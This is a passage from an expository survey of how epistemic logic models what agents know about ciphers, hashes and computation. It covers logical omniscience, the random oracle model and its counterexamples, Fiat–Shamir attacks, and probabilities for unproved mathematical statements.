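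| Registers | a register that he cannot open might hold any other number |
| Deduction rules | no rule takes him from the ciphertext to its contents without the key |

Blank tokens require the least new machinery, since they change only which points an agent can tell apart. But besides the problem with "said", they stop an agent from noticing that it has received the same ciphertext twice. Pucella describes a refinement that avoids this by giving each ciphertext its own token, and strings avoid it automatically. Tokens hide a message only if the system contains another point where the agent holds a different ciphertext, and run-dependent encryption has a similar requirement.

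Cohen and Dam keep the cipher fixed and let the names of messages change. On their definition, an agent knows that a message M has a property if, at every point the agent considers possible, the message corresponding to M has that property. A renaming specifies which messages correspond. It must turn the agent's actual local state into its local state at the other point, and it must preserve any structure that the agent can detect with its keys. Bob holds {attack}ₖ but not k, so a renaming may exchange {attack}ₖ and {retreat}ₖ. The corresponding message at the other point then does not contain "attack", so Bob does not know that his message does. Carol uses k, so every renaming must leave both ciphertexts unchanged, and she knows that {attack}ₖ contains "attack".

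This definition keeps the S5 axioms and a weaker form of closure under logical consequence, in which an agent can use any valid inference that mentions only keys it uses. Agents can also learn about ciphertexts they cannot open. In the shared-key version of the Needham–Schroeder protocol, Alice cannot decrypt the packet she forwards to Bob, but she knows it contains the new key and her own name because the server's replies always have the same form. The 2017 models should give the same result, provided the server is honest in every run Alice considers possible.

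The drawback is that formulas become harder to interpret. On Cohen and Dam's definition, it is true that "Bob knows that he received {attack}ₖ", even though he cannot decrypt it, because at the other point the name refers to {retreat}ₖ, which is what he received there. Cohen and Dam's 2007 paper, *A Complete Axiomatization of Knowledge and Cryptography*, separates the two meanings with two kinds of quantifier. One ranges over messages as values, and Bob knows of each value he receives that he has received it. The other ranges over descriptions such as {attack}ₖ, and he need not know which description fits. Halpern and colleagues draw much the same distinction with strings and terms.

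The 2007 paper goes further than the translation of BAN logic by giving a complete set of axioms and rules, though one rule needs infinitely many premises, and by connecting knowledge to static equivalence, a standard concept in protocol analysis. Two collections of messages are statically equivalent if every equality test that an agent can compute has the same result on both. For some ciphers, researchers have proved that no efficient algorithm can tell statically equivalent collections apart, so conclusions about knowledge carry over to realistic attackers. However, every message in Cohen and Dam's models can be described by a term, whereas an agent in the 2017 models can suspect that a string is random junk from an intruder. Halpern and colleagues regard this difference as an obstacle to proving any formal correspondence between the two approaches.

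Van Ditmarsch and colleagues come closest to the idea in the 2017 paper, with virtual agents that take over encryption and decryption. Halpern and colleagues describe the idea as similar to their own, but without probability or any connection to BAN logic. The virtual agents have a practical advantage because van Ditmarsch and colleagues implemented them in DEMO, a program that checks whether statements about knowledge are true in a model.

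### Large numbers in two worlds

Gattinger and van Eijck, in *Towards Model Checking Cryptographic Protocols with Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, address a more practical difficulty, the number of worlds a model needs. If Jan thinks of a number from one to ten and his daughters try to guess it, an ordinary model needs ten worlds. For a 64-bit number it would need more than 10¹⁹. They use two worlds, however large the range is. In one, a register holds the actual number, say 6, and in the other it holds some unspecified number other than 6. Only Jan can tell the two worlds apart.

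The main example is the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two people agree on a secret key over a public channel. In a version with unrealistically small numbers, Alice and Bob publicly agree on the prime 23 and the base 5. Alice picks the secret exponent a = 6 and announces A = 5⁶ mod 23, which is 8. Bob picks the secret exponent 15 and announces 5¹⁵ mod 23, which is 19. Alice then computes 19⁶ mod 23 and Bob computes 8¹⁵ mod 23. Both get 2, their shared key. The eavesdropper Eve hears 23, 5, 8 and 19. If she were logically omniscient and knew the formula Alice had used to compute A, she would know both a and the key.

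In the register model Eve knows neither, because the register for A stores the number 8 but not the calculation that produced it. She therefore considers it possible that a is 7, although 5⁷ mod 23 is 17. Agents cannot learn the connection from an announcement either, since an announcement can equate a register with a number or another register, but not with an expression such as 5ᵃ mod 23.

Unlike run-dependent multiplication, this approach keeps all of arithmetic true in every world, but the agents lose part of their knowledge of the protocol. Even Bob does not know that A is 5ᵃ mod 23, although he and Alice agreed on the procedure. The modeler also has to decide what each agent can compute, because a command can place a result in an agent's register even if the agent lacks the numbers needed to calculate it. The language includes fast operations, such as modular exponentiation and testing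 for primes, but not factoring or recovering exponents, whose difficulty Gattinger and van Eijck describe as an article of faith in cryptography.

The compact models made it possible to check the exchange automatically. With 16-bit registers, a standard algorithm took 81 seconds. A method that tests randomly chosen values took 3.5 seconds, and its running time hardly depended on the size of the registers. Random testing can give a wrong answer, but for many formulas the chance of error can be made as small as desired by taking more samples.

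### Having a message and knowing a fact

The remaining approaches limit deduction directly. Dechesne and Wang use one expression for having a message, such as a password, and another for knowing a fact. An agent who has a secret s can compute its hash h(s), but no rule lets an agent derive s from h(s). An agent can therefore know that someone else has the password without having it.

One example is a protocol for gossiping safely. Charley has a secret s and wants to find out whether Alice has it too, without giving it away. He sends her its hash, h(s). If she has s, she returns a hash of h(s) and s together, which she could not compute without s. If not, she says so. The approach keeps the ordinary knowledge operator for facts, including facts about who has which messages, and removes omniscience only for the messages themselves. That is enough for many protocols, but the logic cannot describe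 an agent who has a ciphertext and is unsure what it encrypts, because its notion of having a message does not cover what the message might contain.

Designers of privacy-friendly systems face the same problem. Antignac and Le Métayer (2014), in *Privacy by Design*, consider commitments, which fix a value while keeping it hidden from the recipient. On the standard definition of knowledge, a recipient who knows the commitment would also know the value, or at least its possible values. Their logic therefore adds an algorithmic knowledge operator X to the usual K. Necessitation and closure under known implication do not hold for X. An agent extends its knowledge only by the deduction rules the modeler gives it.

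A second paper, *Privacy Architectures* (Antignac and Le Métayer, 2014), applies this approach to an electricity meter. The meter records a household's consumption, computes the bill and sends the total to the provider with a certificate. The logic shows that the provider obtains the total and can know that it is correct, but never obtains an individual reading. The logic's proof system is sound and complete, and a computer can decide every question in it as long as the agents' deduction rules are decidable.

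These results depend on how well the rules capture what an agent can infer. One rule in the paper lets an agent infer from equal hashes that the inputs were equal, although a real hash function can give different inputs the same hash. A more important limitation is that the rules can miss what an agent could learn by guessing. Suppose a meter published the hash of each reading, and a reading could take only a hundred values. The provider could hash all hundred and compare them with the published hashes. But if no rule lets it derive a reading from a hash, the readings will still count as private in the logic. Antignac and Le Métayer leave quantitative measures of privacy and the use of outside information to later work. A model that records queries to a random function handles this case better, as it does with guesses at a password.

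### Attackers with limited resources

In a survey, Pucella considers protocol analysis largely solved for idealized ciphers and Dolev–Yao attackers. The challenge is real ciphers, whose security depends on how much an attacker can compute. Cryptographers usually require semantic security, which means that seeing a ciphertext does not help an efficient algorithm work out anything about the message. Pucella argues that possible worlds are good at separating the possible from the impossible but less good at separating the easy from the difficult. A satisfactory account would need a concept of resource-bounded knowledge that does not obey the usual closure laws, and in 2013 the existing logics of this kind seemed too immature.

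Pucella also co-authored the 2017 paper, which instead keeps the closure laws and changes what agents are uncertain about. This gives BAN logic a clear meaning but does not meet the challenge, because the definition covers only whether an agent can generate a string and does not count the steps involved. An attacker who can try a thousand keys and one who can try a trillion differ only if the modeler gives them different guesses at the start. Halpern and colleagues say that they have sidestepped the question of what an adversary can compute by leaving it to the extraction rule.

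Later logics offer partial answers. Solaki's extension of step-by-step reasoning accounts for the resources that each inference uses, but semantic security concerns every efficient algorithm, not a fixed list of rules. In *Knowledge on a Budget* (2026), an agent that had used its budget to obtain a ciphertext and a full description of the cipher would get all their consequences without using any more of it. Leuștean and Macovei's 2021 protocol logic still assumes ideal ciphers.

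## How much logical omniscience remains?

Run-dependent encryption stops Bob from knowing what a ciphertext contains, but it leaves the rest of his logical omniscience intact. He still knows every statement that is true in every run, including all tautologies and all arithmetic truths that do not involve the cipher. For example, he knows that 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is prime, although he has never tested it.

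An agent also knows everything that follows from the answers it has received. Suppose an agent learns about a run-dependent function H only by querying H. Then the agent knows every statement about H that is true of all functions that meet the modeler's constraints and agree with the agent's recorded answers, however long a proof would be.

The remaining logical omniscience can matter even in cryptography. In some public-key systems, the public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem* (Artemov and Kuznets, 2009) credits Halpern with observing that a logically omniscient agent who knows the product also knows the primes. Varying the encryption function does not change this, because factoring is ordinary arithmetic. If each public key has the same private key in every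 run, every agent knows which private key is Alice's.

Halpern and colleagues do not discuss this case. It is not a problem for their translation of BAN logic, because the translation defines a good key by who can extract it, and an eavesdropper who starts without Alice's private key still cannot generate it. But if a modeler used K to say that the eavesdropper does not know the private key, the statement would be false.

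Artemov and Kuznets also propose a stricter test for omniscience than their earlier one, which concerned only the length of proofs. A system passes if some algorithm can find a proof of F in time polynomial in the length of "F is known" whenever that claim is valid. They prove that the common modal logics of knowledge fail unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If one of these logics passed, it would provide a fast way to recognize tautologies, which exists only if P = NP. The same argument applies to the run-dependent models, because their agents still know every tautology.

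### Coloring a graph

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. A three-coloring gives each point one of three colors so that no line joins two points of the same color. Checking a proposed coloring is easy, but every known method for deciding whether one exists can take time that grows exponentially with the number of points.

Suppose that a system contains a run for every possible graph on 1,000 points. An agent can query any of the 499,500 pairs of points to find out whether a line joins them. Once the agent has queried every pair, all the runs it considers possible contain the same graph. That graph either has a three-coloring or does not, so the agent knows which. It knows this as soon as the last answer arrives, even though there are about 10⁴⁷⁷ ways to color the points with three colors.

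If the graph has a three-coloring, the agent also knows a particular one, because whether a given coloring works depends only on the graph, which the agent now knows completely. Bob, by contrast, could know that "attack" had an encryption without knowing which string it was, because the string differed between runs.

The agent often knows whether a three-coloring exists before it has queried every pair. Adding a line never makes a graph easier to color, so the agent knows that a three-coloring exists if one would exist even with lines joining all the unqueried pairs. It knows that none exists if the lines it has already found rule one out. With four points and six pairs, only the graph with all six lines has no three-coloring. The agent therefore knows that a three-coloring exists once it finds a missing line, but after five answers of "joined" it still needs the sixth. In the model, the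 agent must solve two coloring problems after every query, which comes to almost a million for 1,000 points.

### Queries and steps of computation

The model limits the number of queries an agent makes, and so how much information it obtains, but not the number of computation steps it performs on that information. Suppose two agents have received the same 20 answers, but one has been calculating all day while the other has been idle. Both consider the same functions possible, so the definition of K gives them the same knowledge of the function.

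| Task | Queries needed in the model | Computation needed in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Find an input with a given 256-bit hash | about 2²⁵⁶ | at least one step for each query |
| Decide whether a 1,000-point graph has a three-coloring | at most 499,500 | with known methods, can grow exponentially with the number of points |
| Decide whether 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is prime | none | a long calculation |

Counting queries is enough to show that the hash function is secure, but it doesn't show how hard the graph and prime examples are.

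Majer and colleagues treat costs in the same way. A modeler could assign a cost of one unit to each query in their logic, but once the agent had queried the lines, it would still get the answer to the coloring problem at no further cost.

Limiting computation requires a different notion of knowledge. Halpern, Moses and Vardi point out that complexity theorists measure time by counting machine instructions, while a run is divided into rounds whose length the modeler chooses for convenience. In their models of algorithmic knowledge, an agent's algorithm always finishes within one round, so the modeler has to spread a longer calculation over several. The agent with the graph could try a million colorings in each round and record which ones failed. Its algorithmic knowledge would then grow as it worked, but its knowledge in the standard sense would stay the same, because the failures already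 follow from the lines it has found.

### Can multiplication vary between runs?

An agent that knows ordinary addition and the rules x × 0 = 0 and x × (y + 1) = (x × y) + x still knows a number's factors even when multiplication is run-dependent, because addition and these rules determine every product.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses an example from Stalnaker. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 more easily than they can name the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. A modeler might try to describe such a person by adding a run in which 43 × 37 is 1592. If 43 × 36 keeps its true value of 1548, adding 43 gives 1591, so the rule x × (y + 1) = x × y + x fails in this run. The modeler could change 43 × 36 to 1549, but then the rule fails between 43 × 35 and 43 × 36. Repeating this change all the way down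 makes 43 × 0 equal to 1, which violates the rule x × 0 = 0.

Every run with a wrong product therefore breaks one of the two rules at some step. Bjerring proves something similar about impossible worlds that make every sentence either true or false. In every such world, a contradiction is at most one simple inference away. Either a sentence and its negation are both true, or the truth value of some "if … then" sentence does not match the truth values of its parts. The theorem concerns propositional logic, and runs with wrong products obey propositional logic, so the example of 43 × 37 is only an analogy.

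*Logical omniscience as infeasibility* (Artemov and Kuznets, 2014) traces the problem of omniscience to a similar tension between the simple inferences that rational agents should be able to make and the complex ones that these add up to. A real person can check any step of a multiplication table on request without having checked every step. The possible-worlds definition cannot represent this, because it says that a person knows the rules only if they hold throughout every run that the person considers possible.

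Weaker constraints do not solve the problem. The modeler could require only that x × 0 = 0, that x × 1 = x, and that the order of the factors does not matter. Many functions satisfy these conditions, so the agent would not know the factors of 1591, but it also would not know that 43 × 37 is 43 more than 43 × 36. Adding the distributive law, x × (y + z) = (x × y) + (x × z), would restore this knowledge but determine every product again, because every positive whole number is a sum of ones.

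Halpern and Pucella ask how, in their model of primality, someone who understands basic multiplication could include a world in which a composite number is prime. They answer by leaving the details of multiplication out of the description from which the person builds the worlds. Formally, each world is a standard model of arithmetic with additional labels marking certain numbers as prime or not prime.

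This works only because their language cannot connect the labels to multiplication. If we added the sentence "1591 is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1", Alice would know it was true, because multiplication is the same in every world. She could still be unsure whether 1591 has the label "prime", but she would then be ignorant of how the label applies, not of any fact about multiplication.

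The same repair is harder to apply to the graph example. If the agent knows what a three-coloring is and can recognize a correct one, the answer to "Does this graph have a three-coloring?" must be the same in every run with that graph. A modeler could let the answer vary between those runs to keep the agent ignorant of it, but would then have to make the agent unable to recognize a solution.

Encryption is a better candidate than multiplication because its users can manage with much weaker rules. Suppose there are two messages, two keys and eight possible ciphertexts. Each of the four combinations of message and key needs a different ciphertext, so there are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 possible encryption functions. An agent that learns one value still considers 210 of them possible. The fixed rule for pairing does not reduce these numbers, since it covers only how agents join messages. A full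 specification of the cipher would leave one function, as the rules of multiplication do. But people can use encryption software competently without understanding its specification, whereas someone who cannot get from 43 × 36 to 43 × 37 does not understand multiplication.

### Choosing the hard facts by hand

A critic can object that the construction does not explain Bob's ignorance. The modeler decides that encryption is hard and lets it vary, and Bob's ignorance follows from that decision. A modeler could do the same with a cipher that a child could break, and Bob would still be unable to read the messages in the model.

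Similar objections apply to other repairs. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* calls simply listing the sentences an agent knows a vacuous solution, because a list does not explain how or why the agent knows them. Bjerring wants a method for selecting suitable impossible worlds, not just an assurance that some collection would work. Halpern and Pucella accept that each of the four approaches they compare needs an account of where its added component comes from.

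The best reply is that the choice is explicit and suited to the application. Anyone who reads the 2017 paper can see that encryption varies and pairing does not, and can dispute either decision. Halpern and colleagues present their constraints as assumptions for that paper and mention that other settings may need different ones. Cryptographers also have evidence about which functions are hard, such as long records of failed attacks. The choice also has consequences that nobody assumed. For example, Halpern and colleagues did not stipulate that the two readings of "Bob said {attack}ₖ′" would differ, but this followed from the model.

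This reply is convincing for ciphers, where the hard function is easy to identify. It is weaker for the graph, where letting any single function vary would remove something a competent agent knows.

Awareness sets can handle the graph, but only if the modeler makes a more arbitrary choice. Halpern and Pucella note that awareness is easy to model when it depends only on which basic statements an agent has thought of. But an agent that has queried every pair of points has thought of every basic statement about the graph. The modeler must therefore exclude the statement about three-colorings from the agent's awareness set, along with any other consequence that seems too hard, either one by one or by some further rule.

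A knowledge algorithm also involves choices. Halpern, Moses and Vardi acknowledge that how a local state is divided into data and algorithm depends on the application. A cryptographic key can count as data or as part of the decryption procedure. But if an algorithm tries a million colorings of the graph without success and returns "?", anyone can run it and see why the agent does not know the answer.

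A modeler could combine these choices by letting the cipher vary between runs and using an algorithm to limit what agents work out from the answers they receive, much as *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* combines standard and algorithmic knowledge. The result would be less simple than the 2017 approach.

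## When does a random function misrepresent a real one?

A real cipher or hash function is a short program, not a function drawn at random from all possible functions. A model that replaces it with a random function is therefore accurate only if real agents can find out no more about the program than they could about the random function. Under a widely believed assumption, this condition holds when the function depends on a secret key that the agent lacks. It can fail when everyone has the complete program, as with a public hash function.

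### Functions with a secret key

*How to Construct Random Functions* (1986), by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, begins with a boast by Alan Turing. He had written a small program for a computer in Manchester that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the output for a number they had not tried.

Their paper turns this challenge into a definition. Suppose that a secret key s of n random bits selects a function F_s from a family. A tester is an efficient program that asks for the function's values at inputs of its choice and then outputs "yes" or "no". It may know everything about the family except s. Its advantage is the difference in how often it outputs "yes" to F_s and to a truly random function R:

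|Pr(the tester outputs "yes" to F_s) − Pr(the tester outputs "yes" to R)|

The family is pseudorandom if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage, meaning that for every polynomial p, the advantage stays below 1/p(n) once n is large enough.

Goldreich and colleagues prove that pseudorandomness can be defined equivalently by an exam. An agent queries the function as many times as its computing power allows, then chooses a new input. An examiner shows it the function's value at that input and a random string, in random order. If the family is pseudorandom, no efficient agent can identify the value noticeably more than half the time, so it cannot predict the value either.

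This ignorance comes entirely from limited computation. Suppose keys, inputs and outputs all have 128 bits. Two queries are usually enough to rule out every key but the right one, although no known method could find that key in a reasonable time. If a modeler kept the real program in every run and let only the key vary, Bob would typically know the whole function after two queries. With a random function, he knows only the two values he has seen, which describes much better what he can use.

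### A tree of generators

A table for a random function on 128-bit strings would need about 4 × 10⁴⁰ bits. The 1986 construction of a pseudorandom function needs only the key and a pseudorandom generator. The generator is a program G that stretches a random n-bit seed into 2n bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones.

F_s is defined by a binary tree with the key s at its root. Applying G to the string at any node gives two halves, which go to the node's left and right children. F_s(x) is the string at the end of the path that starts at the root and follows the bits of x in order, going left for 0 and right for 1. Computing it doesn't require storing the tree, because an input of d bits takes only d uses of G.

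A generator with two-bit seeds is far too small to be secure, but it shows the steps.

| Seed | Left half of G's output | Right half of G's output |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10 | 11 |
| 01 | 11 | 00 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 |
| 11 | 00 | 01 |

If the key is 10 and the input is 011, going left from 10 gives 01, going right from there gives 00, and going right again gives 11, so F₁₀(011) = 11. The input 101 also reaches 00 after two steps and then goes right, so it has the same output. Such repetitions would let a tester distinguish a small tree from a random function, but with 128-bit strings they are too rare for a tester to find.

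The proof that the construction works replaces the tree with random strings one level at a time. In the i-th version, the strings at level i are random and G determines everything below them. Version 0 is F_s and version d is a random function. If a tester has advantage δ between these two, then some pair of neighboring versions must differ by at least δ/d. Neighboring versions differ only in whether the strings on one level are outputs of G or random. A tester that makes q queries meets at most q of these outputs, so it must be able to tell a single output from random with an advantage of at least δ/(dq). If no test of comparable running time can do that with an advantage above ε, then

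δ ≤ d × q × ε

For example, with 128-bit inputs, a trillion queries (about 2⁴⁰) and ε = 2⁻⁸⁰, the advantage is at most 2⁻³³, or about one in nine billion.

The argument assumes that such generators exist. According to Bogdanov and Rosen's survey *Pseudorandom Functions: Three Decades Later*, pseudorandom functions exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If P equaled NP, an efficient program could find a key that matched a pseudorandom function's answers. The existence of pseudorandom functions would therefore imply that P is not equal to NP, which nobody has proved.

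### Why the replacement is safe here

Goldreich and colleagues recommend first designing a protocol with a truly random function and proving it secure, which is often easy, and then replacing the random function with a pseudorandom one.

Message authentication is a simple case. Alice and Bob share s, and Alice attaches the tag F_s(m) to each message m so that Bob can check who sent it. If the function were random and tags had 128 bits, a forger's guess at the tag for a new message would be right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. If some efficient forger did noticeably better against F_s, a tester could run the protocol with that forger and output "yes" when a forgery succeeds. This tester would distinguish F_s from a random function, which is impossible if F_s is pseudorandom.

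The argument holds only if the protocol and the forger use the function solely by querying its values. A protocol that applies the function to its own key breaks this condition. If we change a single value of any pseudorandom function so that F_s(s) is a string of zeros, the new function is still pseudorandom, because a tester who doesn't know s has almost no chance of querying that input. But if Alice sent F_s(s), an eavesdropper who knew about the change would recognize it. The language of Halpern and colleagues allows such messages, because a key k is a message term, and so {k}ₖ is too.

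Apart from such cases, the secret-key setting suits the 2017 paper well, because an eavesdropper on a shared-key protocol lacks the key.

### When everyone has the program

A public hash function has no secret key, but cryptographers often analyze it as a random function, using the random oracle model that Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway set out explicitly in 1993. Cryptographers first prove a scheme secure when all parties can query a random function. They then replace the random function with a real hash function and give everyone its program.

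The definition of pseudorandomness does not help with this second step, because a tester with the program can compute one value itself and compare it with the answer to a query on the same input. The two always match if the function is the real one and almost never match if it is random.

Canetti and colleagues showed in 1998 that a scheme can have a structural flaw despite a security proof in Bellare and Rogaway's model, so an attack need not exploit a weakness in the particular hash function. Many cryptographers had believed otherwise, although Bellare and Rogaway had warned that such a proof did not guarantee the security of the real scheme.

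One example shows how a random function can misrepresent any single real function, such as the standard hash function SHA-256. In this protocol, Alice receives a message m, queries the random function H, and reveals her secret if H(m) equals SHA-256(m). She almost never reveals it when H is random, but always does when SHA-256 replaces H.

A defender can reply that nobody should fix the hash function before designing the protocol. Instead, a setup step could pick a function f_s at random from a large family and publish its description s. The protocol cannot mention s in advance, so the trick with SHA-256 no longer works. Canetti and colleagues therefore asked whether any family could be good enough.

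### Correlation intractability

A good substitute for a random function should at least avoid striking coincidences between inputs and outputs. Canetti and colleagues make this precise by calling a relation evasive if an efficient agent that queries a random function H has only a negligible chance of finding an input x for which (x, H(x)) satisfies the relation. For long outputs, "the output is all zeros" is evasive, but "the output begins with 0" is not, because about half of all inputs satisfy it. A family of functions is correlation intractable if every evasive relation remains hard to satisfy for someone who has the published description s.

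No such family exists, and the proof is short. We can consider a toy family of four functions whose descriptions, inputs and outputs are each two bits long.

| Function | Input 00 | Input 01 | Input 10 | Input 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₀₀ | **10** | 01 | 11 | 00 |
| f₀₁ | 00 | **11** | 10 | 01 |
| f₁₀ | 11 | 00 | **01** | 10 |
| f₁₁ | 01 | 10 | 00 | **01** |

Let the relation contain exactly the pairs on the diagonal: 00 with 10, 01 with 11, 10 with 01, and 11 with 01. In general, it pairs each description s with f_s(s). The relation pairs each input with at most one output, so a random function with k-bit outputs satisfies it at a given input with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. The relation is therefore evasive when k is large. But whichever function the setup step publishes, anyone can satisfy the relation by using that function's description as the input.

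The proof requires inputs as long as the function's description, and some positive results are possible for shorter inputs. Canetti and colleagues report one by Kobbi Nissim, which applies if the evasive relation is easy to check and is fixed before the function is chosen. The function's description is then a list of random strings, and its value at x is the first string on the list that does not satisfy the relation with x. For 256-bit inputs and outputs, a list of 384 strings takes up about 12 kilobytes. If the relation pairs an input with at most half of the possible outputs, the probability that the list fails for that input is at most 2⁻³⁸⁴. There are at most 2²⁵⁶ such inputs, so the probability that the list fails for at least one of them is at most 2²⁵⁶ × 2⁻³⁸⁴ = 2⁻¹²⁸. Inputs that the relation pairs with more than half of the outputs are hard to find because the relation is evasive.

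A designer can thus protect against one known coincidence but not against all of them. Nissim also found an easily checked evasive relation on sequences of inputs and outputs that no family resists.

### From a coincidence to an insecure scheme

Canetti and colleagues use the diagonal relation to build a flaw into a secure digital signature scheme. They add a rule that the signer reveals the secret signing key if a message and its hash satisfy the relation. With a random function, nobody can find such a message, so the scheme remains secure. With the family f_s, an attacker can get the key by asking for a signature on s.

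This gives a different bad scheme for each family. To get one scheme that fails with every family, they number all the efficient programs and let the message specify both a program and a description. The signer would then have to run whatever program the message specified, and no single polynomial bounds the running time of all these programs. In the final version, the sender must therefore supply a short proof that the check would succeed, which the signer can verify quickly. The resulting scheme is secure with a random function but insecure with every real one.

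The three authors disagreed about what to conclude and published their disagreement. Ran Canetti considered the random oracle model a bad abstraction. Oded Goldreich thought it could serve as a sanity check that rules out some insecure designs, but not as evidence that the others are secure. Shai Halevi still preferred standards with security proofs in the model to standards without them, because the proofs rule out a broad class of attacks. He also wanted "less artificial" examples of failure.

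### Were the counterexamples too artificial?

No sensible designer would add a rule that reveals the signing key, and the original paper calls its own schemes unnatural. For years, this unnaturalness was the main defense of the random oracle model. Work on the Fiat–Shamir transformation, a standard way to remove interaction from a proof, has since weakened that defense.

In an interactive proof, a verifier sends random challenges that the prover cannot predict. The Fiat-Shamir transformation replaces each challenge with a hash of the conversation so far, so the prover can produce the whole proof alone. David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern showed in 1996 that this is secure if the hash function is random. *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) traces a series of increasingly practical counterexamples. In the latest, from 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron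 Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov broke the security of a widely used type of proof system when it relies on a real hash function. Systems of this type help secure some blockchain networks.

The attack uses the same kind of self-reference as the diagonal relation. These systems prove statements about a program's output, and that program can itself compute the hash function that generates the challenges. A dishonest prover can exploit this to get a false statement accepted. Proofs in the random oracle model do not cover the attack because they fix the program before introducing the random function, so the program cannot compute that function.

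Reactions to the attack differed. *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), from a series of blog posts about it, calls ideal models "bogus" and warns that they can create confidence in totally insecure schemes. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, on Bruce Schneier's security blog, welcomes the theory but predicts no practical attacks, because the situations are "still highly contrived". Arnon and Yogev find the result particularly alarming.

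The disagreement is partly about which parts of an example have to be natural. The proof system is real, but the program in the false statement is peculiar. That is not very reassuring when an attacker can choose the program, and Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, points out that in modern proof systems an attacker often does. Fenzi also extends the attack to other systems in which a program generates the statement to be proved. These results answer Halevi's request for less artificial examples.

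Both papers also offer repairs. Arnon and Yogev make the prover solve a computational puzzle before each challenge. Solving it takes more work than the program in the statement can perform, but the verifier can check the solution quickly. They prove that this is secure in a model where the program can also query the random function and where the ordinary transformation fails. The proof covers only three-message protocols, and attacks that exploit the structure of a real hash function may fall outside the model. Fenzi's repair is simpler. It derives the first challenge from the statement itself instead of from the program that generates it, and Fenzi proves that this works for generated statements.

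A public program can sometimes replace a random function if the agents who hold it are limited enough. For example, under weak assumptions, *Fiat-Shamir for Bounded-Depth Adversaries* gives explicit hash functions for certain proofs against attackers limited to very shallow circuits.

### Ignorance that the real program removes

The results in these cryptographic papers bear on models that use random functions, though none of the papers discusses the knowledge operator K. Suppose that a modeler represents a real public hash function f_s by a random function H with 256-bit outputs. Let φ be the statement that the pair (s, H(s)) satisfies the diagonal relation. Before Eve makes any query, the model contains runs in which φ is false, so she does not know φ, and she gives it a probability of only 2⁻²⁵⁶.

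The real Eve has the program and its description s. She knows φ without running the program, since the relation pairs every description with the function's value at that description. This takes one line of reasoning, which a bounded agent can do. The model's limit on how often she can succeed within a given number of queries is also wrong, because she knows which input to try.

A random function can cause the opposite error to logical omniscience. Its impossible runs can make an agent count as ignorant of something that its real information settles and that it could easily work out. With a fixed function, if an agent counts as ignorant of a plain fact under the standard definition, it really is ignorant of it, but impossible runs remove that guarantee.

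Putting the program into Eve's local state does not solve the problem, for the same reason that the model could not include Bob's knowledge of a cipher's specification. The program is just a string to her unless H matches it in every run, which would make her omniscient about H again. Algorithmic knowledge can describe her better, because her algorithm can use the program and answer "Yes" to φ. But a result about one algorithm does not show that every efficient attacker would fail.

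The 2017 models include both shared-key encryption, which is safer to model as a random function, and public-key encryption, which is less safe because everyone has all they need to encrypt. Halpern and colleagues partly allow for this by letting agents know the public-key encryption of every string they can generate. They mention that the random oracle model is more common in cryptography, but do not discuss when a real function can safely replace a random one.

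For a public function, a modeler can still use a random function to find out which statements of ignorance a protocol needs, and treat each as a separate assumption about the real program. Some of these assumptions are quite plausible. For example, cryptographers have a sound definition of a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find a collision, and the result of Canetti and colleagues does not rule out such functions.

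## Is this a theory of logical uncertainty?

An agent may be unsure what a program will output because it has not seen the input, or because it has not done the calculation. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) illustrate the difference with a computer that runs a known algorithm. If the input depends on a coin toss we did not see, we need an observation to learn the output. If the computer prints whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, we only need to think. Uncertainty about the digit is logical uncertainty, and a theory of it should specify what probabilities a reasoner should assign before finishing the calculation.

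A random function provides part of a theory of logical uncertainty. It gives the reasoner a starting probability for each uncomputed value and a rule for changing that probability. But when the function is uniformly random, the reasoner can never notice a pattern in the values it computes.

### Why every theorem has probability 1

In ordinary probability theory, the probability of a statement is the total probability of the worlds where it is true. A theorem is true in every world, so its probability is 1, whether or not anyone has proved it. This is the numerical counterpart of necessitation.

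The same result follows from the rule that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from any statement of arithmetic, including 1 + 1 = 2. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so φ has probability 0. In either case, the reasoner can't give φ the sensible probability of 1/10.

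The usual defense of the probability rules is that anyone who violates them will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that loses money however things turn out. This defense makes the problem worse. Suppose φ is true and Alice sells a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if φ is true. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can buy the ticket and be sure of a profit, though Alice's only mistake is not knowing a mathematical fact. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that only a logically omniscient person is safe from such bets.

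### Two weaker kinds of coherence

Ian Hacking's remedy, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), was to require a person's probabilities to respect only the logical relations the person has worked out. On his account, someone can know p, and know that p implies q, without knowing q, because they have not yet drawn the inference.

Suppose Alice gives probability 0.3 to "1591 is prime" and 0.2 to "37 divides 1591". She knows that these cannot both be true, so her probabilities must add up to at most 1, as they do here. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 would be incoherent even by Hacking's standard. Once she divides 1591 by 37 and gets 43, she has to change her probabilities to 0 and 1.

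Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) defines coherence relative to a limited set of sentences. An implication constrains the agent's probabilities only if it has a proof whose lines are all in the set. Suppose B follows from A by a proof with a hundred intermediate lines, each of which follows from the line before. If the set contains A and B but none of the intermediate lines, the agent may give A probability 0.9 and B probability 0.4. If the agent adds all the lines to the set, each must be at least as probable as the one before, so B needs a probability of at least 0.9.

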